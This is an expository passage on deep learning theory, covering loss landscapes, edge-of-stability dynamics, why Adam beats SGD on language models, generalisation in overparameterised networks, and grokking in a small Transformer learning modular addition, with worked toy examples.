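That is a real prediction about a finite, nonlinear network that learns features, but someone has to supply the pattern of active neurons. Jarvis and colleagues guessed the pattern for this task. For other cases, they suggest finding it by grouping the activations of a trained ReLU network, but then the theory can explain the training only after it has been done.

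Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn to features that are directions. They consider objects with two properties, shape and colour, and ask whether the difference between a red square and a red circle points the same way as the difference between a blue square and a blue circle. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are parallel. For a linear network trained to the end, they calculate the cosine as

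(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they depend on shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets. If both ratios are 0.25, the cosine is 0.6. If either ratio is zero, it is 1, so a network that only has to report shape and colour separately ends up with perfectly parallel directions.

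The calculation assumes that the data are symmetric between the two values of each property, and that the last layer is always optimal for the current features. An extension to very wide nonlinear networks predicts that the directions are less parallel after a nonlinear step than before it. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in two large models, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

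Simon and colleagues list many more solvable cases, including simplified forms of attention, networks that memorise associations, and networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. In some cases, researchers have proved that networks which learn features need fewer examples than any kernel method with fixed features. Each case isolates one mechanism and relies on its own assumptions about the data, and "no unified framework has emerged".

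*Neural networks* describes the gold standard as an exact solution for the training and test error over time, for networks of any depth and data of any structure. Nobody has found such a solution, and no solvable model combines attention, nonlinear feed-forward layers, changing features and realistic text. Researchers cannot yet calculate from the training data and starting weights which features a language model will learn, or when.

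## Why gradient descent reaches a low loss

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters, so the update rule doesn't guarantee finding the lowest loss. This doesn't matter in linear regression, where the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and researchers long worried that descent would stop in a bad local minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss even though much better settings exist elsewhere.

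Such traps are easy to build. Suppose the model is ReLU(wx) and the data are the two points of the original toy problem, (1, 2) and (2, 3). If w starts at −1, both outputs are zero, and a small change in w leaves them at zero. The slope is therefore zero, so gradient descent never moves w and the loss stays at 6.5, although w = 1.6 would reduce it to 0.1.

Extra parameters make this trap unlikely. If the model adds up ten such neurons, descent reaches 0.1 as long as at least one starting weight is positive. When each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance that all ten start negative is only 1 in 1,024.

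### Saddles and connected valleys

Many points where the slopes are zero are not minima. For the two-parameter model abx, the slopes are zero wherever ab = 1.6, which gives the lowest loss, and also at a = b = 0. The second point is a saddle, because the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. With small steps, gradient descent ends there only if it starts with a exactly equal to −b.

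Gradient descent gets trapped at a point only if no direction leads down. Suppose that at a point where the gradient is zero, each of n directions were independently and equally likely to curve up or down. Only one in 2ⁿ such points would curve up in every direction, so a network with a million parameters would almost never have one. A real network's loss doesn't satisfy these assumptions, so the argument gives only an intuition.

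More parameters can also connect the good solutions. The pairs with ab = 1.6 form two separate curves, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. With a second neuron, the model becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the weights can move from one curve to the other without raising the loss. Starting on the positive curve, a₁ and b₁ shrink to zero while a₂b₂ rises to 1.6, which keeps the sum constant. Then a₁ and b₁ become negative, and their product grows back to 1.6 as a₂b₂ falls to zero.

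Parts of this picture have been proved. Kenji Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that, under mild conditions on the data, deep linear networks trained on squared error have no bad local minima at any width. Nonlinear networks need far more width for similar guarantees. Quynh Nguyen proved in 2021, for a broad class of deep networks, that if one layer has more neurons than there are training examples, the parameter settings with loss below any given value form one connected set. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved in 2019 that gradient descent itself fits the training data if the width exceeds a certain polynomial in the number of examples and layers, and no two inputs are nearly identical. The tangent kernel of such a wide network barely changes during training, so every pattern in the error shrinks steadily.

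Language models are far from meeting these conditions, since their layers have tens of thousands of neurons and their training sets contain trillions of tokens. The evidence at realistic widths is observational. In 2018, teams led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler trained image classifiers from different random starting weights and found curved, low-loss paths between the solutions.

A language model also doesn't reach the minimum loss described in those theorems. It usually trains on most of its text only once and never fits it exactly. Nobody knows how much lower the loss could go with the same architecture.

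### The stability limit

Even in a perfect bowl, descent fails if its steps are too large for the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. Take the loss L = ½Sx², whose curvature is S everywhere. The slope is Sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, and x flips sign and grows at every step. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20:

| Step | x at curvature 19 | x at curvature 21 |
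|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −0.73 | −1.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

With many parameters, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. The sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, or formally the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Textbook theory guarantees that every step lowers the loss as long as the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and gives no guarantee above it.

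When the loss is not a simple bowl, gradient descent can still converge after crossing the threshold. In the abx model, the sharpness at a minimum is 5(a² + b²). Starting from a = 2 and b = 0.1, small steps lead to a = 2.13 and b = 0.75, where the sharpness is 25.6. This is above the threshold for η = 0.1, so descent with that step size can't settle there. Instead it overshoots, and the loss goes 5.0, 5.8, 6.9, 2.4, 0.2. The parameters end near a = 1.31 and b = 1.22, at a flatter minimum whose sharpness of 16 is low enough for descent to settle.

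### Training at the edge of stability

Real networks spend most of their training close to this threshold. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew, as in the right-hand column above, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

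The sharpness stayed at about 200 and the loss kept falling, though no longer at every step. Textbook theory predicts that training should have diverged. Cohen's team called the earlier, steady rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the regime that follows it the edge of stability. They found both in eleven small networks, each with two kinds of loss, in a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in three standard image networks. When they cut the step size partway through training, the sharpness immediately started rising towards the new, higher threshold.

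A developer could avoid the edge by taking tiny steps, but training would then need far more of them. The sharpness of one VGG image network rose from 6.3 to 2,228 when it was trained with steps small enough to follow the slope exactly. Staying below the threshold throughout would require η under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at η = 0.16.

Convergence theorems in which the loss falls at every step, including that of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, do not describe training at any practical step size. Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, but it is a precise law only for full-batch training. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower.

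### Why training does not blow up

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found what brings the sharpness back down. Picture a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Let v be the position along the valley and x the distance from its floor, so that the loss is

L = g(v) + ½S(v)x²

The slope along the valley is g′(v) + ½S′(v)x². On the floor, where x = 0, the second term is zero, so descent moves in the direction that lowers g, even if the walls get steeper. Away from the floor, the second term pushes v towards places with gentler walls, and the push grows with the square of x. Textbook analyses approximate the loss by a quadratic, in which S is constant, so they don't include this term.

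Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The approximate dynamics are

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

where α measures how strongly ordinary progress raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient. While x is small, y rises. Once y is positive, the swings in x grow. When the size of x passes √(2α/β), y starts to fall, and when y drops below zero the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. After a change of variables these are the equations for predators and prey, where each population checks the other.

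Damian and colleagues proved that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one unstable direction at a time. Usually several directions become unstable together, and the oscillations along them interact chaotically.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by predicting only the average path. With one unstable direction, the average follows

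dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, and it is 2α/β, the square of the turning point in Damian's equations. The same reasoning covers any number of unstable directions. The loss along this averaged path, the central flow, never rises. The ups and downs in a real loss curve come from bouncing between the valley walls, while the average position moves steadily downhill.

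The central flow's predictions were tested on six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer were trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, and an LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba were trained to sort sequences. The central flow generally stayed close to the real parameters over long stretches of training, and it predicted the size of their swings and the smoothed loss curve.

That is a strong test because the theory predicts the path of a whole network, not just one summary number. But the networks were small, the derivation is informal, and the theory doesn't yet cover random batches or momentum (averaging recent gradients), both standard in practice. The predictions are also less accurate with very large learning rates, with ReLU, and with the loss that language models use.

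### Why Adam beats plain descent on language models

Developers train language models with Adam, which usually reaches a much lower loss than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The competing explanations for this share the idea that SGD uses one learning rate for every parameter, and that the most sensitive parameters limit how large that rate can be.

Rare tokens may be one reason gradient descent is slow. Suppose the loss is a sum of quadratic bowls, one per token, each weighted by the token's frequency, and that a common token makes up half the text and a rare one a thousandth. With a learning rate of 2, gradient descent fits the common token in one step, but more than doubling the rate makes it unstable. At the original rate, each step removes only 0.2 per cent of the error on the rare token, so halving that error takes 346 steps. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount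 in the direction that lowers the loss, so it reduces the error on both tokens at the same speed. Adam behaves similarly because it divides each slope by its recent size.

One rare token hardly affects the average loss, but rare tokens together make up much of the text in language data. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that SGD made little or no progress on the rare tokens when training a small GPT-2, while Adam improved on all tokens. They reproduced the gap with images by adding about 10,000 artificial classes, with five examples each, to the ten classes of handwritten digits, which have about 5,000 examples each. Gradient descent almost stalled on the rare classes, which made up half the data, while Adam learned both halves. The gap appeared even in full-batch training, so random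 batches do not cause it. Sign descent did about as well as Adam, whereas normalising only the overall length of the step helped less.

Another proposed explanation is uneven curvature. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) reports that the Hessian differs greatly between blocks of a Transformer's parameters. For example, if one block has curvatures of 1 and 2 and another has 1,000 and 2,000, a learning rate safe for the second is far too small for the first. The number of steps plain gradient descent needs depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 2,000 here, even though the ratio within each block is only 2. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) proves a bound for Adam on quadratic losses that depends on the largest ratio within any one block. It also finds that curvature varies less between blocks in convolutional networks, and that SGD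 performs about as well as Adam on those networks.

Adam may also steer training towards flatter regions of the loss, where it can take larger steps. Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that its oscillations have this effect. When they removed this effect from their equations, the loss fell more slowly.

These accounts are compatible, so showing that each cause can produce a gap doesn't settle which of them matters in practice. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, varied the suspected causes separately, tuning the learning rate and momentum each time:

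- A GPT trained on the human genome, with a vocabulary of only five tokens of nearly equal frequency, still did better with Adam. Rare tokens are therefore not necessary for a gap.
- A Vision Transformer trained on a collection of 19,167 image classes, many of them rare, could do better with SGD. Neither rare classes nor a Transformer's mix of components is sufficient.
- Replacing attention with convolutions in a language model left SGD's final loss about 10 per cent above Adam's, compared with 8 per cent with attention. So attention isn't necessary either.

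Batch size, however, had the same effect in every setting. With the amount of training data fixed, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, had already found that well-tuned SGD with momentum performs similarly to Adam on language models when batches are small.

A method that keeps only the sign of the slope gains a lot from large batches, because averaging over more examples makes the sign more reliable. If the true slope is 0.1 and the noise from a single example has a standard deviation of 1, the sign computed from one example is right 54 per cent of the time, while the sign of the average over 400 examples is right 98 per cent of the time. Developers favour large batches because they make good use of many chips at once.

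Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, compared the step sizes of Adam and SGD. In a model with 130 million parameters, Adam had effective learning rates of roughly 100 to 10,000 because it divides by small gradients, while SGD diverged at learning rates above 0.5. SGD could not use higher rates because gradients spiked suddenly in some layers and were very uneven across tokens. Clipping these irregular gradients allowed SGD to train a model with a billion parameters at a learning rate of 300, and its loss fell from more than 50 per cent above Adam's to about 3.5 per cent above.

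This is the best evidence that most of the gap comes from how large a step SGD can take without becoming unstable. It is also consistent with the other accounts, since rare tokens and uneven curvature might each make one part of a network need smaller steps than another.

### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the step in a different way. Steepest descent chooses, among all updates of a given size, the one that lowers the loss fastest, so the choice depends on how size is measured. Measuring size by the ordinary length of the update gives gradient descent, while measuring it by the largest change to any single parameter gives sign descent.

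Muon uses the fact that most parameters belong to matrices, which act on vectors. It measures an update by its spectral norm, the most by which the update can stretch any vector. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, the steepest update is

ΔW = −ηUVᵀ

which keeps the gradient's directions and makes all their strengths equal. Take the gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It stretches the vector (1, 1) by 3 and the vector (1, −1) by 1. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which gives a matrix that doubles (1, 1) and sends (1, −1) to zero, so the weaker direction gets no update at all. Muon's version is the identity matrix, which treats both directions equally.

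Computing a full decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. It applies momentum before this step. Developers usually train the embeddings and the output layer with Adam instead.

Reports of Muon's advantage over Adam vary. In 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as Adam to reach the same loss. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, who tuned each method carefully, found a smaller benefit that shrank as models grew, from 1.4× at 100 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. Differences in tuning can easily have an effect that large. The steepest-descent argument can't determine which method is better, because it gives the best update for a given measure of the update's size but doesn't show which measure suits a network.

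### Why the sharpness rises

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises to that value. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know the reason, and later work on central flows still takes the rise as an observation without explaining it.

The abx model illustrates one possible reason that sharpness increases during training. If a and b both start near zero, the sharpness is about 8 at the start of training and 16 at the end. The prediction changes by bx when a changes by one, so the prediction becomes more sensitive to a as b grows, and more sensitive to b as a grows. Researchers have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in two-layer linear networks, as *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for one tiny nonlinear classifier with suitable starting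 weights and step sizes.

For ordinary networks, researchers have found only patterns in how sharpness rises during training. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), the rise is larger with more data, more layers and bigger batches. It vanishes in infinitely wide networks whose training is lazy, which suggests that it is connected to feature learning. Whether flatter solutions also do better on new data is a separate question.

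No one can calculate which optimiser will work best on a new problem. Zhang and colleagues have a simple model of the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD, based on how noisy the gradients are and how fast they change. In their experiments, this batch size depended on the data and the architecture, and even replacing ReLU with the smoother GeLU helped Adam relative to SGD. A good learning rate for a narrow network can also work for a wide one with maximal update parameterisation, but researchers still have to find that learning rate and choose the optimiser by trial and error.

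## Why networks with more parameters than data still generalise

Image classifiers with far more parameters than training images do well on new images, despite the long-standing textbook warning that a model with more parameters than training examples would fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern.

### Memorising random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the puzzle sharper. They took CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs each belong to one of ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A frog might now count as a truck, and the next frog as a ship, so there was nothing left to learn. They then trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings as before. The test accuracies below are for training without any regularisation (extra measures against overfitting):

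| Network | Parameters | Fit to random labels | Test accuracy after true labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

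Classical learning theory explains generalisation by what a model can fit. If a family of models can match only a few of the possible labellings of the training data, a good match is unlikely to be luck. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the family's best member fits random labels. It is highest for a family that can fit any labels, and the theory then gives no guarantee of generalisation. Counting only the functions that gradient descent reaches doesn't help, because some of them fit random labels.

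Regularisation doesn't fully explain why these networks generalise either. Inception reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy without a penalty on large weights or random cropping of the images, and adding both raised it only to 89.05 per cent.

The experiment also shows that size does not explain generalisation. The same Inception network, with the same number of parameters and the same training method, generalised from the true labels but only memorised the others. The fully connected network had slightly more parameters than Inception and did far worse on true labels. Any explanation of these differences must involve both the data and the solutions each network tends to find.

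Memorising and learning can also happen together. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even networks trained on only random labels learn something about the images, which can help or hurt later training on other labels.

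### Double descent in a small example

As a model gains parameters, its error on new data often falls, then rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, also happens in linear regression, where we can work out every step by hand.

Suppose several instruments measure the same quantity, and each reading is off by +1 or −1 at random. The task is to predict the quantity from a weighted sum of the readings. There are two training examples, with true values 2 and 3. The first instrument read 1 and 2, which gives the original toy problem again. The second read 1 and 4, the third 3 and 2, and the fourth 3 and 4. Instruments 5 to 40 repeat these four patterns on the training examples, but all the instruments err independently on new ones. If new values are 2 or 3 with equal probability, the average squared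 error on them is

6.5 × (1 − sum of weights)² + sum of squared weights

The first term is the error from scaling the true value wrongly, and the second comes from the instruments' errors.

| Instruments | Weights | Sum of squared weights | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.5, −0.5 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.49 |
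| 4 | 0.14, 0.25, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.232 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.014 to 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.06 |

With two instruments, only one pair of weights fits both examples. That pair also fits the accidental errors in the readings exactly, which takes a large weight on one instrument and a negative weight on the other. With three or more instruments, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and the table gives the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Adding an instrument can never increase this smallest sum, because the new instrument's weight can be zero. In this example, adding instruments also spreads the weight over more readings, whose errors partly cancel.

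If all weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution without an explicit penalty on the size of the weights. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights remain a combination of those inputs, and only one such combination fits the data. Any other solution equals this one plus a component that has no effect on the training examples and only makes the weights larger.

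Whether a preference for small weights helps depends on the data. It helps in this example because every instrument measures the right quantity. If the extra instruments measured unrelated things on a similar scale, the minimum-norm solution would still give them weight. With enough of them, the useful instrument's weight would shrink towards zero and the error would climb back towards 6.5.

In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, the Harvard researchers Alexander Atanasov, Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan study such effects with renormalisation theory. Physicists use this theory to show how the effects of many random details can combine into changes to a few parameters. The researchers solve the ridge regression model, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights.

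In the instrument example, the weights add up to 13/14 with either 4 or 40 instruments. Ridge regression on the true values with a penalty of 1 would give exactly the same number. The random errors in the readings therefore act like a ridge penalty, even though nobody added one.

This simplified model has fixed features, so it cannot show what happens when a network learns its own. According to Europa Press, Pehlevan suggests that the same mechanism might explain why large networks avoid overfitting. Spektrum's *ChatGPT, Claude und Co* presents the puzzle as solved in its headline but describes only a possible explanation in the text.

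### Simplicity and compression

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of these effects is unique to neural networks or contradicts what statisticians already knew. He writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did," and points out that double descent was in print by 1989.

Wilson's main idea is the soft inductive bias. A designer can allow a model to use very complicated functions but give preference to the simple ones among those that fit, instead of restricting it to simple functions. His example is a polynomial with powers up to the 15th and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a line if the data lie on one and uses higher powers otherwise. In his tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial.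 Such a model can also fit pure noise. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a kernel method with no hidden layers to train, to reproduce the results on partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

He then turns to bounds that depend on the trained model rather than on everything its family could fit. If a trained classifier compresses into a file of C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

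where n is the number of training examples. The reasoning is that few short files exist. A bad classifier is very unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck, so if only a few candidates could have been written so briefly, probably none of the bad ones did.

For example, suppose a classifier fits 50,000 images perfectly and compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. With 95 per cent confidence, its true error is then at most 24 per cent. Inception's 1.65 million parameters, stored uncompressed at 32 bits each, would take 53 million bits, and the bound on its error would be over 1,900 per cent, which is meaningless. For 50,000 images, the bound is below 100 per cent only if the classifier compresses to fewer than about 144,000 bits.

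A classifier that fits all 50,000 random labels can't meet that limit. With ten classes, each label takes about 3.3 bits to record, so the full set takes about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the images and the classifier could recover every label, so the classifier must contain at least that much information. The bound can therefore distinguish the networks trained on true labels in Zhang's experiment from those trained on random labels, which measures based on the whole family of models cannot do.

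PAC-Bayes bounds, a related kind, save further bits by describing a whole region of good weights instead of one exact setting. Wilson cites one such bound by Lotfi and colleagues, who showed with at least 95 per cent confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Researchers have also computed meaningful bounds for language models with billions of parameters. Some recent bounds get tighter as models grow, because larger models can compress to a smaller size after training than smaller models do.

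The original puzzle is less acute for language models, though. Wilson notes that many of them are not overparameterised. A model trained on most of its text only once also can't lower its loss much by memorising that text.

### Why should simple solutions be right?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that Wilson and others have changed what "simplicity" describes. In the classical theory it describes a family of models, and a theorem connects it to generalisation whatever the world is like. In the newer accounts it describes an individual model, which may count as simple because it has small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models.

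The simplicity of an individual model also depends on the language used to describe it. A sine wave needs one term if the terms are waves, but many if they are powers of x. Saying that a network prefers simple functions therefore means only that it prefers some functions over others, and we still need to explain why those are the ones that generalise.

The compression bounds are theorems about individual models and hold even when the data are complicated. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible. The bound still gives a valid guarantee for a network that somebody has already trained and compressed, but it can't explain why a network stored in a short file can fit photographs of frogs and trucks, or why training finds a network that compresses so well.

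Wilson gives a partial answer, citing Goldblum and colleagues, who found that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. This is evidence of a match between networks and data, though not a derivation of one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger tendency to be compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that people may create part of the match when they collect and organise data sets, but think this can explain less of it for text from the internet.

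### Does the bias come from gradient descent?

A network's preference for some solutions could come from gradient descent or from the architecture. In deep linear networks, gradient descent from small weights learns the strongest patterns first, which favours solutions built from few patterns. The rival volume hypothesis is that the great majority of weight settings that fit the training data generalise well, so nearly any method of finding one would work.

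Researchers test this by drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data. They can do so only with tiny data sets, because random guesses between two possible labels are all correct once in 65,536 tries for 16 images and once in 4.3 billion for 32.

In 2021, Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD behaves much like random sampling from the networks that fit the training data, using an approximation that assumes infinite width. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by random sampling generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD.

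In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks, each fitted to 16 handwritten zeros and sevens. With Chiang's starting weights, SGD reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on new digits and random sampling reached 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of random sampling hardly changed.

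Chiang's starting weights were large and produced large outputs. Once such a network classified all the training images correctly, its loss and gradients were already close to zero, so SGD stopped improving it. The large weights didn't harm random sampling, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network like this one doesn't change which class it predicts. Peleg and Hein started from networks that random sampling had found, and SGD improved almost all of them.

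Guessing would get about 50 per cent on this task. So, at least with 16 images, the architecture alone accounts for the rise from 50 to about 83 per cent, and SGD for the further rise to 96. Widening the networks helped SGD but made almost no difference to random sampling. Adding layers made random sampling worse, and made SGD worse or left it unchanged.

Mathematical results don't settle the matter either. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied recovering a matrix from too few measurements by writing it as a product of several matrices. They proved that random sampling, for certain activation functions, gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data, and that in the linear case it becomes perfect with increasing depth. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw with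 digits. Gradient descent did well throughout the matrix experiments.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more encouraging result for ReLU networks. If a small network can explain the data, then a large network with randomly drawn weights that fit the data will probably generalise, given enough examples, because the small network fits inside the large one in a huge number of ways. If the small network is 10 neurons wide and the large one 1,000, the 10 useful neurons in each layer must take almost no input from the other 990 in the layer before, which fixes about 10,000 weights. The other 990,000 or so can take almost any value. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the 10,000 rather than the million. This is the compression argument again, but it uses the share of weight settings that work instead of the length of a file.

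The two theorems are compatible. Madhow and Wang's bound still gets weaker as the large network gets wider, so it limits the harm from extra width but doesn't show that extra width helps. They also acknowledge that nobody could run this learner in practice. These experiments can't show whether random sampling would come close to gradient descent on 50,000 images, let alone on a language model's training text.

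### Flat minima

At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Many researchers have proposed that flat minima generalise better, and the compression bounds suggest a reason. A weight that can move by 0.1 without harm takes nearly 7 fewer bits to record than one that can move by only 0.001. Flat regions also take up more volume, so a random search is more likely to land in one. Wilson therefore thinks the link between flatness and generalisation is more than a coincidence.

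Networks can generalise well without the noise from small random batches, which a popular version of this idea credits because it might shake the weights out of sharp minima. Geiping and colleagues trained large image networks with full-batch gradient descent and got nearly the same test accuracy as with SGD. They added explicit regularisation to do it, as Peleg and Hein note.

Flatness also depends on how the weights express a function. The two-parameter model abx predicts 1.6x both when a and b are near 1.26 and when a = 4 and b = 0.4, but its sharpness is 16 in the first case and about 81 in the second. The same rescaling works between the layers of a ReLU network, so it can make a network look sharp without changing its predictions. Wilson accepts this, and adds that flatness is not the only influence on generalisation.

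A high learning rate keeps gradient descent out of sharp minima, but this alone doesn't necessarily improve generalisation. In the abx model, the flatter minimum that gradient descent reached gave exactly the same predictions as the sharper one.

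## How a small Transformer adds numbers

Zhang's experiments with random labels showed that a network can memorise its training data or learn something that works on new examples. Nobody can state exactly what an image classifier has learned when it works on new examples, but researchers can for a small Transformer that adds two numbers.

The task is addition modulo a prime number p, which means adding two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and subtracting p if the total is p or more. If p is 7, then 3 + 5 = 1. This works like arithmetic on a clock with p hours.

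*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer Transformer trained on this task with p = 113. Its input is three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and it predicts the answer at the equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input marks 5 as the number after 4. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer and about 227,000 parameters in all. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

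### Grokking

The network memorised all the training pairs within about 1,400 steps, but it got most other sums wrong. Its accuracy on those sums stayed low for thousands more steps, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

Whether and when the network generalises depends on the amount of training data and on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, Nanda's networks never generalised. When trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, the network had not generalised after 40,000 steps. With 30 to 50 per cent it generalised late, and with 60 per cent or more it did so immediately.

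A likely reason is that memorising needs more weight for every extra example, whereas a rule for addition needs the same amount for any number of examples. With enough examples, the rule needs less weight than memorising, so weight decay favours it. Barez and colleagues note that in 2023 Varma and others used this explanation to predict a new effect called "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if it continues training on too little data. They then confirmed it. The rule for addition replaces memorisation much as Gwern had speculated, though in a tiny network.

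### Addition as rotation

Nanda's team worked out the rule from the trained weights. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Totals of p or more need no special treatment, because adding p to a number makes k full turns and returns to the same point.

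The network has only the coordinates, not the angles, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output matrix can compute the score as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

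Take 3 + 5 with p = 7 and k = 1. The cosines of the two angles are −0.90 and −0.22, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which are the coordinates of the number 1. The scores for this frequency and the two others are:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
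| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

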